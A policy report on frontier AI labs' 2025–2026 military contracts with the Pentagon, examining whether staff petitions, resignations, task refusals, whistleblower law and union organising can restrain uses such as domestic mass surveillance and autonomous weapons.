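# Can internal ethics advocates restrain a frontier lab's military contracts, and what would binding safeguards require?

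## How frontier labs sell AI to the military, and what would count as restraint

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Four of them, Anthropic, Google (through its research unit Google DeepMind), OpenAI and xAI, took on contracts with the US Department of Defense in 2025. People inside and outside the companies have since disputed what the military may do with the models. Internal ethics advocates are employees or executives who try to limit their company's military work on moral grounds. They object mainly to the use of AI for mass surveillance of people in the United States and for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. A red line is a use that a company says it will not allow.

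The military already uses frontier labs' models. Anthropic's model, Claude, reached classified systems through Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Claude was generating proposed targets in the US campaign in Iran. Much of the other use is office work on planning, policy and logistics documents.

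The Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, is also called the Department of War. President Trump rebranded it by executive order in September 2025, although an official change would take an act of Congress (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

### From prototype to classified network

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The amounts actually paid can be far lower. The stated aim was to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself, for a range of military tasks.

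The announcement gave little detail. The news outlet The Intercept later sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted. According to Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", and all four agreements provide for a two-way exchange of information. Biddle describes the arrangement as far more than a sale of software.

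The awards were two-year prototype Other Transaction agreements, as The Decoder's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have landed Pentagon contracts* reported at the time. Unlike most federal purchases, these agreements are not governed by the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which supplies standard clauses and a standard way of settling disputes. The Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's buyers, notes in its *Contracting Cone* that many federal contracting laws, including the Competition in Contracting Act, do not apply to them either. The agreements are meant to attract small businesses and companies that might otherwise avoid military work, according to slides from a Pentagon office, OLDCC (2024).

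Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explains that the Contract Disputes Act does not cover Other Transactions either, so dispute procedures, termination rights and remedies exist only if the parties negotiated them. A lab can therefore negotiate a red line that no standard contract would contain, but if it fails to get one, no default rule will supply it.

A prototype deal can also grow. According to the OLDCC slides, a prototype can lead to a production contract with the same company, provided that the government awarded the prototype competitively and the company completed it successfully. The parties can also expand a deal by amending it. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that in early 2026 the Pentagon set out to widen the 2025 agreements and put the models on its classified networks.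 An employee who saw no reason to object to a prototype in July 2025 might have seen one six months later, when the company was already working with the military and was deciding how far to extend that work.

A classified network is a government computer system for secret information, and the vendor's ordinary staff cannot access it. The Pentagon grades its cloud systems by "Impact Level". Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified data, and GenAI.mil, the chatbot platform that the Pentagon opened to its workforce in December 2025, operates at this level. Level 6 covers secret data, and Breaking Defense (2026) calls "Level 7" a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. Some networks are also air-gapped, or physically cut off from outside networks, so the vendor cannot watch, update or switch off its own model. A lab can log requests and look for misuse on its commercial service,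 but it loses much of that ability on a classified network.

Anthropic's models were the first from a frontier lab on the Pentagon's classified networks. After the company refused the Pentagon's new terms, the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk. That finding bars or discourages the use of a company's products in government work on security grounds. The Pentagon then turned to other vendors, and on 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with eight: SpaceX (by then the owner of xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, gives the purpose as "lawful operational use" at Levels 6 and 7.

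Several of the eight companies mainly sell computing or chips, and the military does not always get a model directly from the lab that made it. It may also come over another company's cloud or inside a product such as Palantir's. Tillipman warns that when a middleman is involved, the lab's agreement with the government may not settle how the military uses the model, because a separate commercial contract between the lab and the middleman may govern instead.

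### The January 2026 memo

The word "lawful" in the May announcement echoes *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a memo of 9 January 2026 in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". Most of its six pages are about speed. Hegseth wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and he created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive any requirement that does not come from statute. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

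In a paragraph near the end, Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He also gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This language lets the government use the AI for anything the law permits, without further limits set by the vendor. Officials and reporters also use the phrase "all lawful purposes" to mean the same thing.

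The two instructions overlap but are not identical. "Any lawful use" is a contract term that removes written limits. Tillipman reads the sentence about usage policies as also covering technical safeguards, since a model that refuses a lawful request because of its maker's policy also constrains lawful use. Hegseth's remarks support that reading. In a speech on 12 January, he said the Pentagon would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars" (quoted in Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2026). The same legal commentary noted in February that the Pentagon had not yet published the standard wording.

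The case for the rule is partly democratic, since nobody elected the labs' executives. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs the Pentagon's technology programmes, as arguing that the military's rules and policies cannot lie in the hands of a single company. Commanders also need to know that a tool will work. Critics can accept all of this and still object, as Tillipman does, that bilateral contracts are a poor place to settle questions of surveillance and lethal force whichever party prevails, because they bind only their signatories and lack the public deliberation that goes into a statute. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a law article on the memo, objects instead that the "any lawful use" mandate shifts risk management onto the government just as retirements, buyouts and job cuts are reducing the number of officials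 who would have to do it.

Sales to the US government need not include this term. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, drafted a similar licence for "any lawful Government purpose" but backed away from it in a revised proposal in June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

### Who inside a lab can say no

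A lab's chief executive decides whether it takes military work, subject to the board of directors, which can dismiss the chief executive. In the 2026 deals, the executives were much more visible than the boards. OpenAI negotiated its classified agreement within a few days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced amendments by posting an internal memo on X. Tillipman attributes those amendments to a public backlash rather than to any formal legal or governance review.

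Once talks begin, salespeople and contract drafters have the most influence. At Google, the cloud business deals with the government and obtained the security authorisations for classified work, while Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models. Lawyers can strike out a clause or warn that it conflicts with company policy. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports Google's answer to the BBC, which was that it checks contracts with public bodies for compliance with its AI principles and its rules on acceptable use, and that staff have ways to raise concerns. The review is a real check, but Google runs it and also wants the contract.

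Research leaders have a different kind of power, because they direct the people who adapt a model for military use, test it and set its filters, and they can decline or delay that work. But they do not sign the contract, and they may not hear of it in time. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the company's classified deal, which went ahead anyway. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), another DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues were still unaware of the agreement because Google had never clearly told them that it was negotiating or had signed.

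Once a lab signs a contract, hardly anyone in the company can refuse a particular use. Altman told OpenAI's staff in March 2026, "You do not get to make operational decisions." Google's contract gives it no right "to control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*.

### Stopping a contract, changing its terms, changing its use

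People who call for restraint on military AI may want any of three things, and achieving one does not necessarily advance the others.

The plainest form of restraint is to stop a contract. In 2018 Google chose not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after thousands of employees signed a petition and several resigned. Stopping a contract removes one supplier, so how much it restrains the military depends on who else is selling. Michael has called it irresponsible to be "reliant on any one partner", in an interview cited in the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. In September 2026 he told reporters that about 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic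 by October*). Michael has an interest in making the switch look easy, and Toh and Mullins wrote in October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. Even on their account, the refusal delayed the Pentagon and perhaps left it with weaker models, but did not leave it without frontier AI.

A lab can instead sign and try to change the terms. A possible example comes from papers released through The Intercept's lawsuit. They included an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 agreement in which the Pentagon sought a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would seldom refuse a military user's request. OpenAI told Biddle that this was an early draft and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove the phrase after the company rejected it. If so, someone at OpenAI objected to a draft and got it changed. But The Intercept had asked only for final, signed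 documents, and a government lawyer at first confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. Outsiders therefore could not tell which text was in force or whether anyone was following it.

The remaining option is to change how the military uses the system after signing, mainly through the safety stack, the vendor's technical safeguards around a model, such as refusal training, filters and monitoring. OpenAI says it keeps control of its safety stack and has security-cleared staff involved. Tillipman thinks this may be the most meaningful protection on offer, because a filter can block an act as it happens, whereas a contract claim comes months or years later. Of the protections, it is also under the most pressure. Turner wrote that Google had committed to modifying its safety filters at the government's request. In June 2026 President Trump directed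 national security agencies to use contract clauses ensuring that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system the agencies rely on, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026).

### Four questions for any safeguard

A petition, an ethics board, a contract clause and a statute have little in common as institutions. The same four questions can nevertheless test each of them:

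- Who can detect a breach?
- Who decides that it is a breach?
- What follows if it is?
- Who can remove the safeguard, and do they have to tell anyone?

A safeguard is binding if someone can detect a breach, a breach has consequences, and the party being limited cannot secretly remove the safeguard on its own. Few real arrangements meet all three conditions, and checking each condition helps show where a given arrangement is weak.

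One simple test of restraint is whether a company keeps its published promises. After Project Maven, Google published AI principles in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

The pledge was public, but detecting a breach required knowing what Google had sold and how the customer was using it. Staff on a project might know this, but colleagues elsewhere in the company often would not, and the public would depend on leaks or on litigation like that which The Intercept needed to get its redacted pages. On a classified network, even the project's own engineers may be unable to see how the model is used.

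Google itself decided whether a contract broke the pledge. The wording left room for interpretation, since people can disagree in good faith about whether software that sorts drone footage is AI "for weapons", or about which surveillance norms are internationally accepted.

Because a statement of principles is not a contract with employees or the public, neither had an obvious way to enforce it. A breach could bring embarrassment, resignations and trouble with recruiting. In 2018 these consequences were enough to end a contract, but their severity depends on how many people find out about the breach and how much the company needs those people.

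Google could remove the pledge without anyone else's consent. In February 2025 it revised the principles and took the explicit pledge off its public website, citing global competition in AI and calling for companies and governments to cooperate on national security. Because the pledge had been public, readers could compare the old text with the new and see what was gone, which they could not have done with a private rule. Google received its $200 million prototype award that July, five months after it removed the pledge.

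## Petitions and open letters from staff

Executives can ignore a petition, so it can work only by changing what they expect to happen next. Signatures suggest that some of the people who build the product may leave. If the letter becomes public, it brings the company unwanted attention. It can also make the military wonder whether a supplier with an unhappy workforce will still be delivering in three years. That doubt can work against the signatories, because the military may find other suppliers.

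The belief that petitions work comes largely from the 2018 case at Google, which people on both sides of the 2026 disputes still use in their arguments.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to pick out objects in drone video automatically. Its early demonstration was crude. For $120,000, a startup trained a model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project. Google joined in September 2017. Its software labelled buildings and other objects in the footage so that Air Force analysts could find targets faster.

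Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. Emails in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) give larger figures. Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, put the company's share at $15 million over 18 months and expected the programme's budget to reach $250 million a year. She also linked the deal to the Pentagon's planned $10 billion cloud computing contract. Google worked through a middleman, ECS Federal, under terms that barred press releases unless both sides agreed. Fei-Fei Li, the cloud unit's head scientist, warned colleagues that the subject was "red meat to the media". Black thought the news would get out anyway and wanted Google to announce it first.

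Reporters revealed Google's drone AI contract with the Pentagon in March 2018. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel it, and at least a dozen resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Firstpost put the figures at 4,600 signatories and 13 resignations. The signatories wanted Google to give up "warfare technology" altogether.

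On 1 June Greene told her division that there would be "no follow-on to Maven". Android Authority (2018) reported that she said the backlash had been bad for the company, and *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) described Google as hoping to head off a rebellion. Both accounts fit the idea that petitions work by making a company fear departures and bad publicity. However, Google finished the work and let the contract lapse in March 2019 rather than cancelling it, and Greene's division was still pursuing the $10 billion cloud contract when she spoke.

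After Google's contract ended, different companies handled different parts of Maven. Kraus writes that Google's algorithms stayed in use and that another company maintained them until Apple bought it in early 2020 and stopped the work. Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, had told staff in an email obtained by The Intercept (2019) that the new vendor would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud servers and that Google's internal ethics review had approved this. Microsoft and Amazon also took on Maven work, according to contracts that Carnevale describes in *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018*. Palantir had been working on a display platform for Maven since 2018, while Google was still under contract, although The Next Web (2019) relayed a report that Palantir had taken over after Google left. Palantir's platform became Maven Smart System,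 and in May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on its contract to $1.3 billion.

Kraus calls the protest a major setback for the project, but the setback was temporary. By 2022 an American unit was using Maven to pass possible targets to Ukrainian forces, as many as 267 in a day. The petition had a more lasting effect on Google, which stayed wary of defence work for some years.

### The joint letter of February 2026

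Google's staff petitioned alone in 2018. In late February 2026, as Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon were collapsing, employees of Google and OpenAI published a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked both companies to "continue to refuse" the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. By writing together, they were trying to stop each company from using the excuse that the other would sign a deal. Nearly 50 people at OpenAI and 175 at Google had signed when The Decoder covered the letter, and more than 100 Google employees had separately petitioned the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. By 10 March the joint letter had almost 900 signatures, according to Fortune (2026).

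OpenAI signed its classified deal anyway and announced it on Friday 27 February, hours after the Pentagon said it would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. By Monday, Altman was announcing tighter wording on domestic surveillance, including surveillance using commercially purchased data.

Tillipman credits the staff letter and a user boycott together for that change, and there is evidence for each. Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, reports that many OpenAI employees had signed the letter and that Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist there, wrote publicly that he did not think the deal "was worth it". Other staff wanted independent lawyers to read the whole contract and explain it to them. Altman apologized to employees for a "sloppy" deal before he shared the apology with the public.

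Users also reacted quickly, and their boycott embarrassed OpenAI but did little immediate damage to its business. On Saturday 28 February, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 per cent in a day and its daily US users fell 13 per cent, while Claude went to the top of Apple's US App Store, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). But these were daily swings, and by Sunday ChatGPT's US audience was only 2 per cent smaller than a week earlier. Its mobile audience was still 60 times Claude's.

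The Pentagon had its own reasons to agree. It had just broken with Anthropic, and the replacement deal looked shaky. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Altman approached Emil Michael to rework the contract. A Pentagon official then said the added language showed that the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". The concession therefore helped the Pentagon in its argument with Anthropic.

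All of this happened within about three days, so timing alone cannot separate the causes. But the order of events is evidence against the letter being the sole cause, since it was already public when OpenAI signed, and Altman spent the weekend defending the original deal (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). The content of the amendment is further evidence. The signatories had named two uses, but the new wording dealt only with surveillance, which Altman said had drawn "so much focus". He may have asked for limits on both uses and obtained only one. The most likely explanation is that staff dissent added to a wider public reaction, and that OpenAI changed the term the Pentagon could most easily give up.

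### Google's letter of April 2026

On 27 April 2026 more than 600 Google employees wrote to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. More than 20 of them were directors, senior directors or vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026).

The demand was broader than in 2018, when the immediate target was one contract, because the organisers thought contractual limits would be unenforceable. They said Google had proposed wording against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human control, but Pentagon policy bars outsiders from imposing controls on its AI systems. Without a refusal, the signatories wrote, harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them" (News India Times, *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai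 To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*).

Google signed the deal at four o'clock that afternoon, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed': Google DeepMind Scientists Revolt Over Secret Pentagon Deal* (2026) quotes Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, as saying he was "incredibly ashamed". The letter continued to collect signatures, reaching about a thousand. Management told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the military.

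Google's deal attracted much less public attention than OpenAI's had. A comparison of two companies cannot prove much, but it suggests that a staff letter achieves more when customers and the press are also angry.

### Dismissals at Google and Microsoft

Microsoft employees, like Google's before them, petitioned their company in February 2019 to drop a contract worth about $480 million to adapt its HoloLens headset for soldiers. Chief executive Satya Nadella refused, saying Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that citizens of democracies had elected. Two years later the Army moved the headset to production under a contract worth up to about $22 billion.

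Staff at Google and Amazon have campaigned since 2021 against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that the two companies hold with the Israeli government. They began with an anonymous letter. In April 2024 some of them occupied Google offices in New York and California. Google dismissed 28 people within days and, by the organisers' count, about 50 in all, and the contract continued.

A similar campaign at Microsoft had some success. In August 2025 the company fired several protesters, including two who had taken part in a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith. In September it cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit, after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Smith credited the newspaper's reporting. The protesters had kept raising the issue for more than a year, but the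 journalists had evidence of a specific use that broke Microsoft's terms.

In these cases the companies fired people for occupying offices and disrupting work, not for signing a letter. Still, a third of those who signed Google's April letter asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

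### A signing decision with invented numbers

Suppose a company signs a military contract when the profit, plus the cost of the government retaliation it avoids by signing, exceeds the loss it expects from staff departures. That loss is the number of staff signatories, times the share who will leave, times the cost of replacing each person who leaves. Every figure in this table is invented.

| | No threat of retaliation | Threat of retaliation |
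|---|---|---|
| Profit from the contract | $10 million | $100 million |
| Retaliation avoided by signing | $0 | $200 million (a 20% chance of losing $1 billion) |
| Signatories | 4,000 | 600 |
| Share who leave | 2% (80 people) | 1% (6 people) |
| Cost of each departure | $0.5 million | $5 million |
| Expected loss from departures | $40 million | $30 million |
| Decision | Declines, as 10 < 40 | Signs, as 300 > 30 |

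In the right-hand column, 60 people, or one signatory in ten, would have to leave before the company changed its mind. Without the threat of retaliation, 20 would be enough. In this calculation, signatures matter only by raising the number of departures that executives expect, so a dozen resignations may persuade them more than another thousand signatures.

Military contracts grew between 2018 and 2026. Google's share of Maven was $15 million over 18 months, while the 2026 deals were worth up to $200 million each. The initial count of staff signatures fell over the same period from about 4,000 to about 600, although the later group included more people whom Google would struggle to replace. Government retaliation was new in 2026. Google had let a contract lapse in 2018 and kept bidding for others, but the government responded to Anthropic's refusal by ordering every federal agency to stop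 using the company's products.

The formula fits 2018 less well if the contract's value includes the $250 million a year that Google's sales team expected. A dozen resignations could not have outweighed that much revenue, so Google must have either feared wider damage to its reputation and recruiting or believed that it could give up Maven and still win other military work.

### Why the later letters achieved less

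Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, blames layoffs and cost-cutting for weakening tech workers' position. She also told the journalist Beatrice Nolan that Google learned from Maven to restrict internal communication, and that it shut down many mailing lists and its internal social network. Workers' weaker position and these restrictions could both help explain why fewer people signed. The job market explains less about DeepMind's researchers, whom other labs would gladly hire. However, OpenAI and xAI, two obvious places for them to go, had accepted similar terms.

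Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $111 billion in 2017 and about $400 billion in 2025. This growth makes it easier for the company to absorb staff departures, but also easier to do without a $200 million contract, so its size is limited evidence of how much influence staff have.

Google's rivals had also been willing to sign at the time of Maven. Amazon competed for it, and Black described the bidding as a five-month race among "AI heavyweights". By April 2026, though, the rivals had already signed, so Google would have stood out by refusing. According to Tillipman, Altman had made a similar point to OpenAI's staff in March, saying that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would in effect tell the government "We'll do whatever you want".

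Secrecy affected the two staff campaigns differently. Google also concealed Maven, but staff learned of it roughly six months into an 18-month contract. That left them a year before it expired, and management could give way without breaking an agreement. In 2026 the press reported the negotiations in advance, yet many employees never heard of them. Those who organised a letter delivered it on the day Google signed and had no renewal date to aim at.

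Political pressure is the most obvious difference, and it probably made a refusal in April 2026 much more damaging to Google. It cannot explain the whole change, because Google's return to defence work began earlier. The company won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in December 2022 and dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025, almost a year before Hegseth's memo. Google's leaders were still undecided when staff petitioned in 2018, but they had already decided that they wanted the business by the time the government began to punish refusal.

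### Whether staff should have a say

The Pentagon objects on democratic grounds to limits set by a lab's executives. That objection applies at least as strongly to limits set by a few hundred of the lab's employees, who also do not see the intelligence behind military decisions.

Some add that protest leads to deaths. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, a member of the Maven team wrote that they would have survived if the project had not been delayed, and he blamed Google's resistance. A Google engineer who had opposed Maven complained to Manson that people who say AI will save lives "don't really specify how". Kraus thinks this complaint is easy to dispute, since AI can spot civilians whom humans miss, but he considers automation's overall effect on civilian deaths unclear. The Kabul claim is also true only if Google's exit slowed Maven a good deal, which is hard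 to reconcile with the military's continued use of Google's algorithms after the company left.

The signatories reply that they are not setting defence policy. In their April letter, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026), Google employees wrote of a responsibility that comes from "proximity to this technology". An employee who asks one company to turn down a contract also leaves the government free to buy elsewhere, as it did in 2018.

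That reply is convincing for a petition at a single company but less so for the joint letter of February. If staff at every frontier lab persuaded their employers to refuse together, the Pentagon would have no comparable supplier, and the labs would have something close to a veto. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School's Accountable AI Lab, wanted the companies to do this, and told Nolan that they could have "stood together against the Pentagon on behalf of the public".

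Such a veto would be less alarming if the law did not reliably rule out the uses that staff fear. Google's signatories had recent reason to doubt that it did. In the month they wrote, President Trump threatened to bomb "every" bridge and power plant in Iran. Experts told the Washington Post that doing so would violate international law.

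## Resignations, refusal to work and union bargaining

Employees who want to go further than a petition can resign, refuse a task or organise a union that could call a strike. Google is the main test case in 2026 because its staff tried all three after it signed its classified deal with the Pentagon in April.

### The resignations of 2026

At least five people publicly connected their departure from a frontier lab to its military contracts:

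- Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned in March. She objected that OpenAI had rushed out its Pentagon announcement before defining limits on surveillance and lethal autonomy.
- René Mayrhofer, a Google director who worked on Android security, announced in June that leaving had become "unavoidable", the word that Collins (2026) quotes in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. According to an unsigned news post, *Only choice to resign* (2026), he had signed the 2018 open letter and thought the new deal contradicted the AI principles that Sundar Pichai published that year.
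- Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, left after failing to prevent the deal. He wrote in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Google's restrictions on military use were "even weaker than OpenAI's" and that he could not stay in good conscience.
- Andreas Kirsch, the DeepMind research scientist who had criticised the deal in April, resigned in October. He told the BBC that Google's oversight was not meaningful or sufficient for military and classified settings, EconoTimes reports.
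- Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, left on 20 October over Google's contracts with the US and Israeli militaries. She had joined in 2023 and worked on routing power through electrical grids more efficiently, according to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*.

The BBC also found that other staff had left or were preparing to leave, but gave no total. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after 27 years to start a company, and some colleagues suspected his departure was linked to the Pentagon contract.

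There is no public sign that any of these resignations changed a military contract. Kalinowski left after OpenAI had announced its tighter wording on surveillance, so her resignation cannot have caused that change. The four Google employees all left after the company had signed. Turner thinks his earlier efforts may have made the Pentagon more hesitant, but he does not claim that his departure had any effect.

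Liguori's resignation probably did have one effect, on employment contracts. She published DeepMind's contract for researchers, which bars them for life from sharing negative opinions about the company. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that after the publicity, DeepMind began looking at amending the clause retroactively. By early November, some of Liguori's former colleagues were openly opposing terms that could silence them after they left, the Polish technology site Spider's Web reported in *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026). OpenAI made a similar retreat in 2024, when journalists revealed the non-disparagement terms in its exit agreements. Departing employees have an advantage in disputes over employment terms because they hold a copy of the document, whereas few of them have ever seen the military contract.

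### Why leaving both raises the cost and removes an objector

When a researcher resigns, the company loses someone who is hard to replace, and others may be encouraged to leave. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that attrition is a major worry for the company's human resources team, and that DeepMind has not laid anyone off in years. If they are right, even a few departures could matter to management.

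But a resignation after a company has signed a contract can influence only the next deal or a renewal, because going back on the current deal would mean a confrontation with the Pentagon. A threat to resign could change the decision if staff made it before the company signed, but executives have reason to doubt such threats, since many more people sign letters than leave.

Another problem, which the economist Albert Hirschman described in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), is that the people who care most about an organisation's failings are often the first to leave, and those who remain then complain less. Liguori had taken part in the union campaign at DeepMind, so her resignation left the union with one fewer supporter in the coming ballot. Her replacement will join knowing that Google sells AI to the Pentagon and will probably mind less.

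Former employees can speak more freely than current staff, if their contracts allow it, and Turner and Liguori both reached a wide audience. But people who leave no longer hear about new military contracts or see changes to the safety filters, so their public evidence becomes outdated while the company's private knowledge stays current.

### Refusing a task

An employee who refuses a task stays in the company and withholds only the work they object to. Refusal can be effective when few people can do the work. In 2018, Bloomberg reported that nine engineers in Google's cloud division had refused to build an "air gap" security feature that would have helped the company win sensitive military contracts. Managers postponed the feature, but by May 2025 Google Cloud was authorised to run its air-gapped appliance on secret Pentagon data, as EconoTimes notes.

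The 2018 engineers could refuse because they were building a distinct feature for a recognisable customer. A general-purpose model has few such features. A researcher who improves Gemini's reasoning does so for both schools and military targeting cells, and a right to refuse "military projects" would not cover that work. The right would mainly help the smaller group who adapt the model for the Pentagon, and managers could reassign their tasks to willing colleagues.

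Liguori improvised her own refusal. Biddle reports that she stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal by combining sick leave with holiday, and by her own account she stayed on leave until she left Google in October. Her leave meant she did not have to take part, but it put little pressure on Google because she had been working on electricity grids.

The law gives little protection to employees who openly refuse military work. Most American employees work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them for any reason that the law does not forbid. California, where Google and OpenAI have their headquarters, forbids retaliation against employees who refuse to break the law. But labs have sold their models for "any lawful use", so an employee would need to show that a particular use was illegal. If that use took place on a classified network, the employee would probably never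 learn about it.

Religious objectors have more protection. US civil rights law requires employers to accommodate an employee's religious practice unless this would impose substantial costs on the business, and it can treat a moral conviction as religious if the person holds it as strongly as a religious belief. A lifelong pacifist might qualify, but someone who would work for the Pentagon under a different president probably would not. In *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), the Supreme Court ruled that a Jehovah's Witness was entitled to unemployment benefits after he quit a foundry that had moved him to a department making tank turrets. The ruling may help people who resign over weapons work, but it does not let them keep their jobs.

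Britain has no general right of conscientious objection at work either. Parliament has created specific rights, such as one for medical staff who do not want to take part in abortions, but none for engineers who object to weapons. An employee with two years' service, or six months' from January 2027, can claim unfair dismissal, but refusing a lawful and reasonable instruction is usually a fair ground for dismissal.

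The Equality Act 2010 protects serious philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones, from the first day of employment. Pacifism could qualify, but a tribunal might regard opposition to one contract as a political opinion. Even if the belief is protected, an employer can sometimes insist on the work if it has a legitimate aim and acts proportionately.

### Reporting concerns about a classified programme

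Most whistleblower laws do not cover a moral objection to something legal. The main US statute for defence contractors' staff, section 4701 of title 10 of the US Code, forbids reprisals against an employee who reports a violation of law, an abuse of authority, gross mismanagement or a substantial danger to public safety. The statute protects the employee only if the report goes to a suitable recipient, such as a member of Congress, the Pentagon's inspector general or a manager responsible for investigating misconduct. Separate rules apply to work for intelligence agencies. An employee who gives classified information to a journalist has no such protection and may be committing a crime.

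Section 4701 covers employees who report problems with a Pentagon "contract or grant". But the frontier labs' 2025 awards were Other Transaction agreements, which Congress defined as transactions "other than contracts, cooperative agreements, and grants". An employee who suffered reprisals might therefore first have to argue that the statute applied.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects certain safety staff at frontier labs who report catastrophic risks. But its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so it offers little protection to an employee worried about a legal but reckless military use.

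British law protects workers who reasonably believe they are revealing a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to health and safety, even if the wrongdoing takes place abroad. They should normally go to their employer or a regulator first, since the conditions for going to the press are much stricter. A worker loses protection if making the disclosure is itself an offence, as it can be under the Official Secrets Act.

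No employment contract in Britain can override this protection, so DeepMind's lifelong clause could not stop a former employee from properly reporting a crime. It could still deter someone from publicly criticising a lawful contract. Liguori wanted to make that kind of criticism, and she told Steinhorn that "criticism is not disparagement".

### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

Once a union wins recognition, the employer must negotiate with it, an obligation that protest does not create. The Next Web argued that collective bargaining was the mechanism left to Google's staff if individual protest led to dismissal, but this overstates the danger of speaking out. Google's best-known dismissals followed office occupations, and Kirsch criticised the Pentagon deal publicly for months before choosing to leave.

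In early May 2026, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) announced that 98 per cent of its members who voted at DeepMind wanted to seek recognition. Nolan (2026) explains in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that only CWU members took part and that there had been no vote among DeepMind's staff in general. Many headlines nevertheless described this as a vote to unionise. People who have already joined a union naturally want their employer to recognise it, so the figure is little evidence of their colleagues' views.

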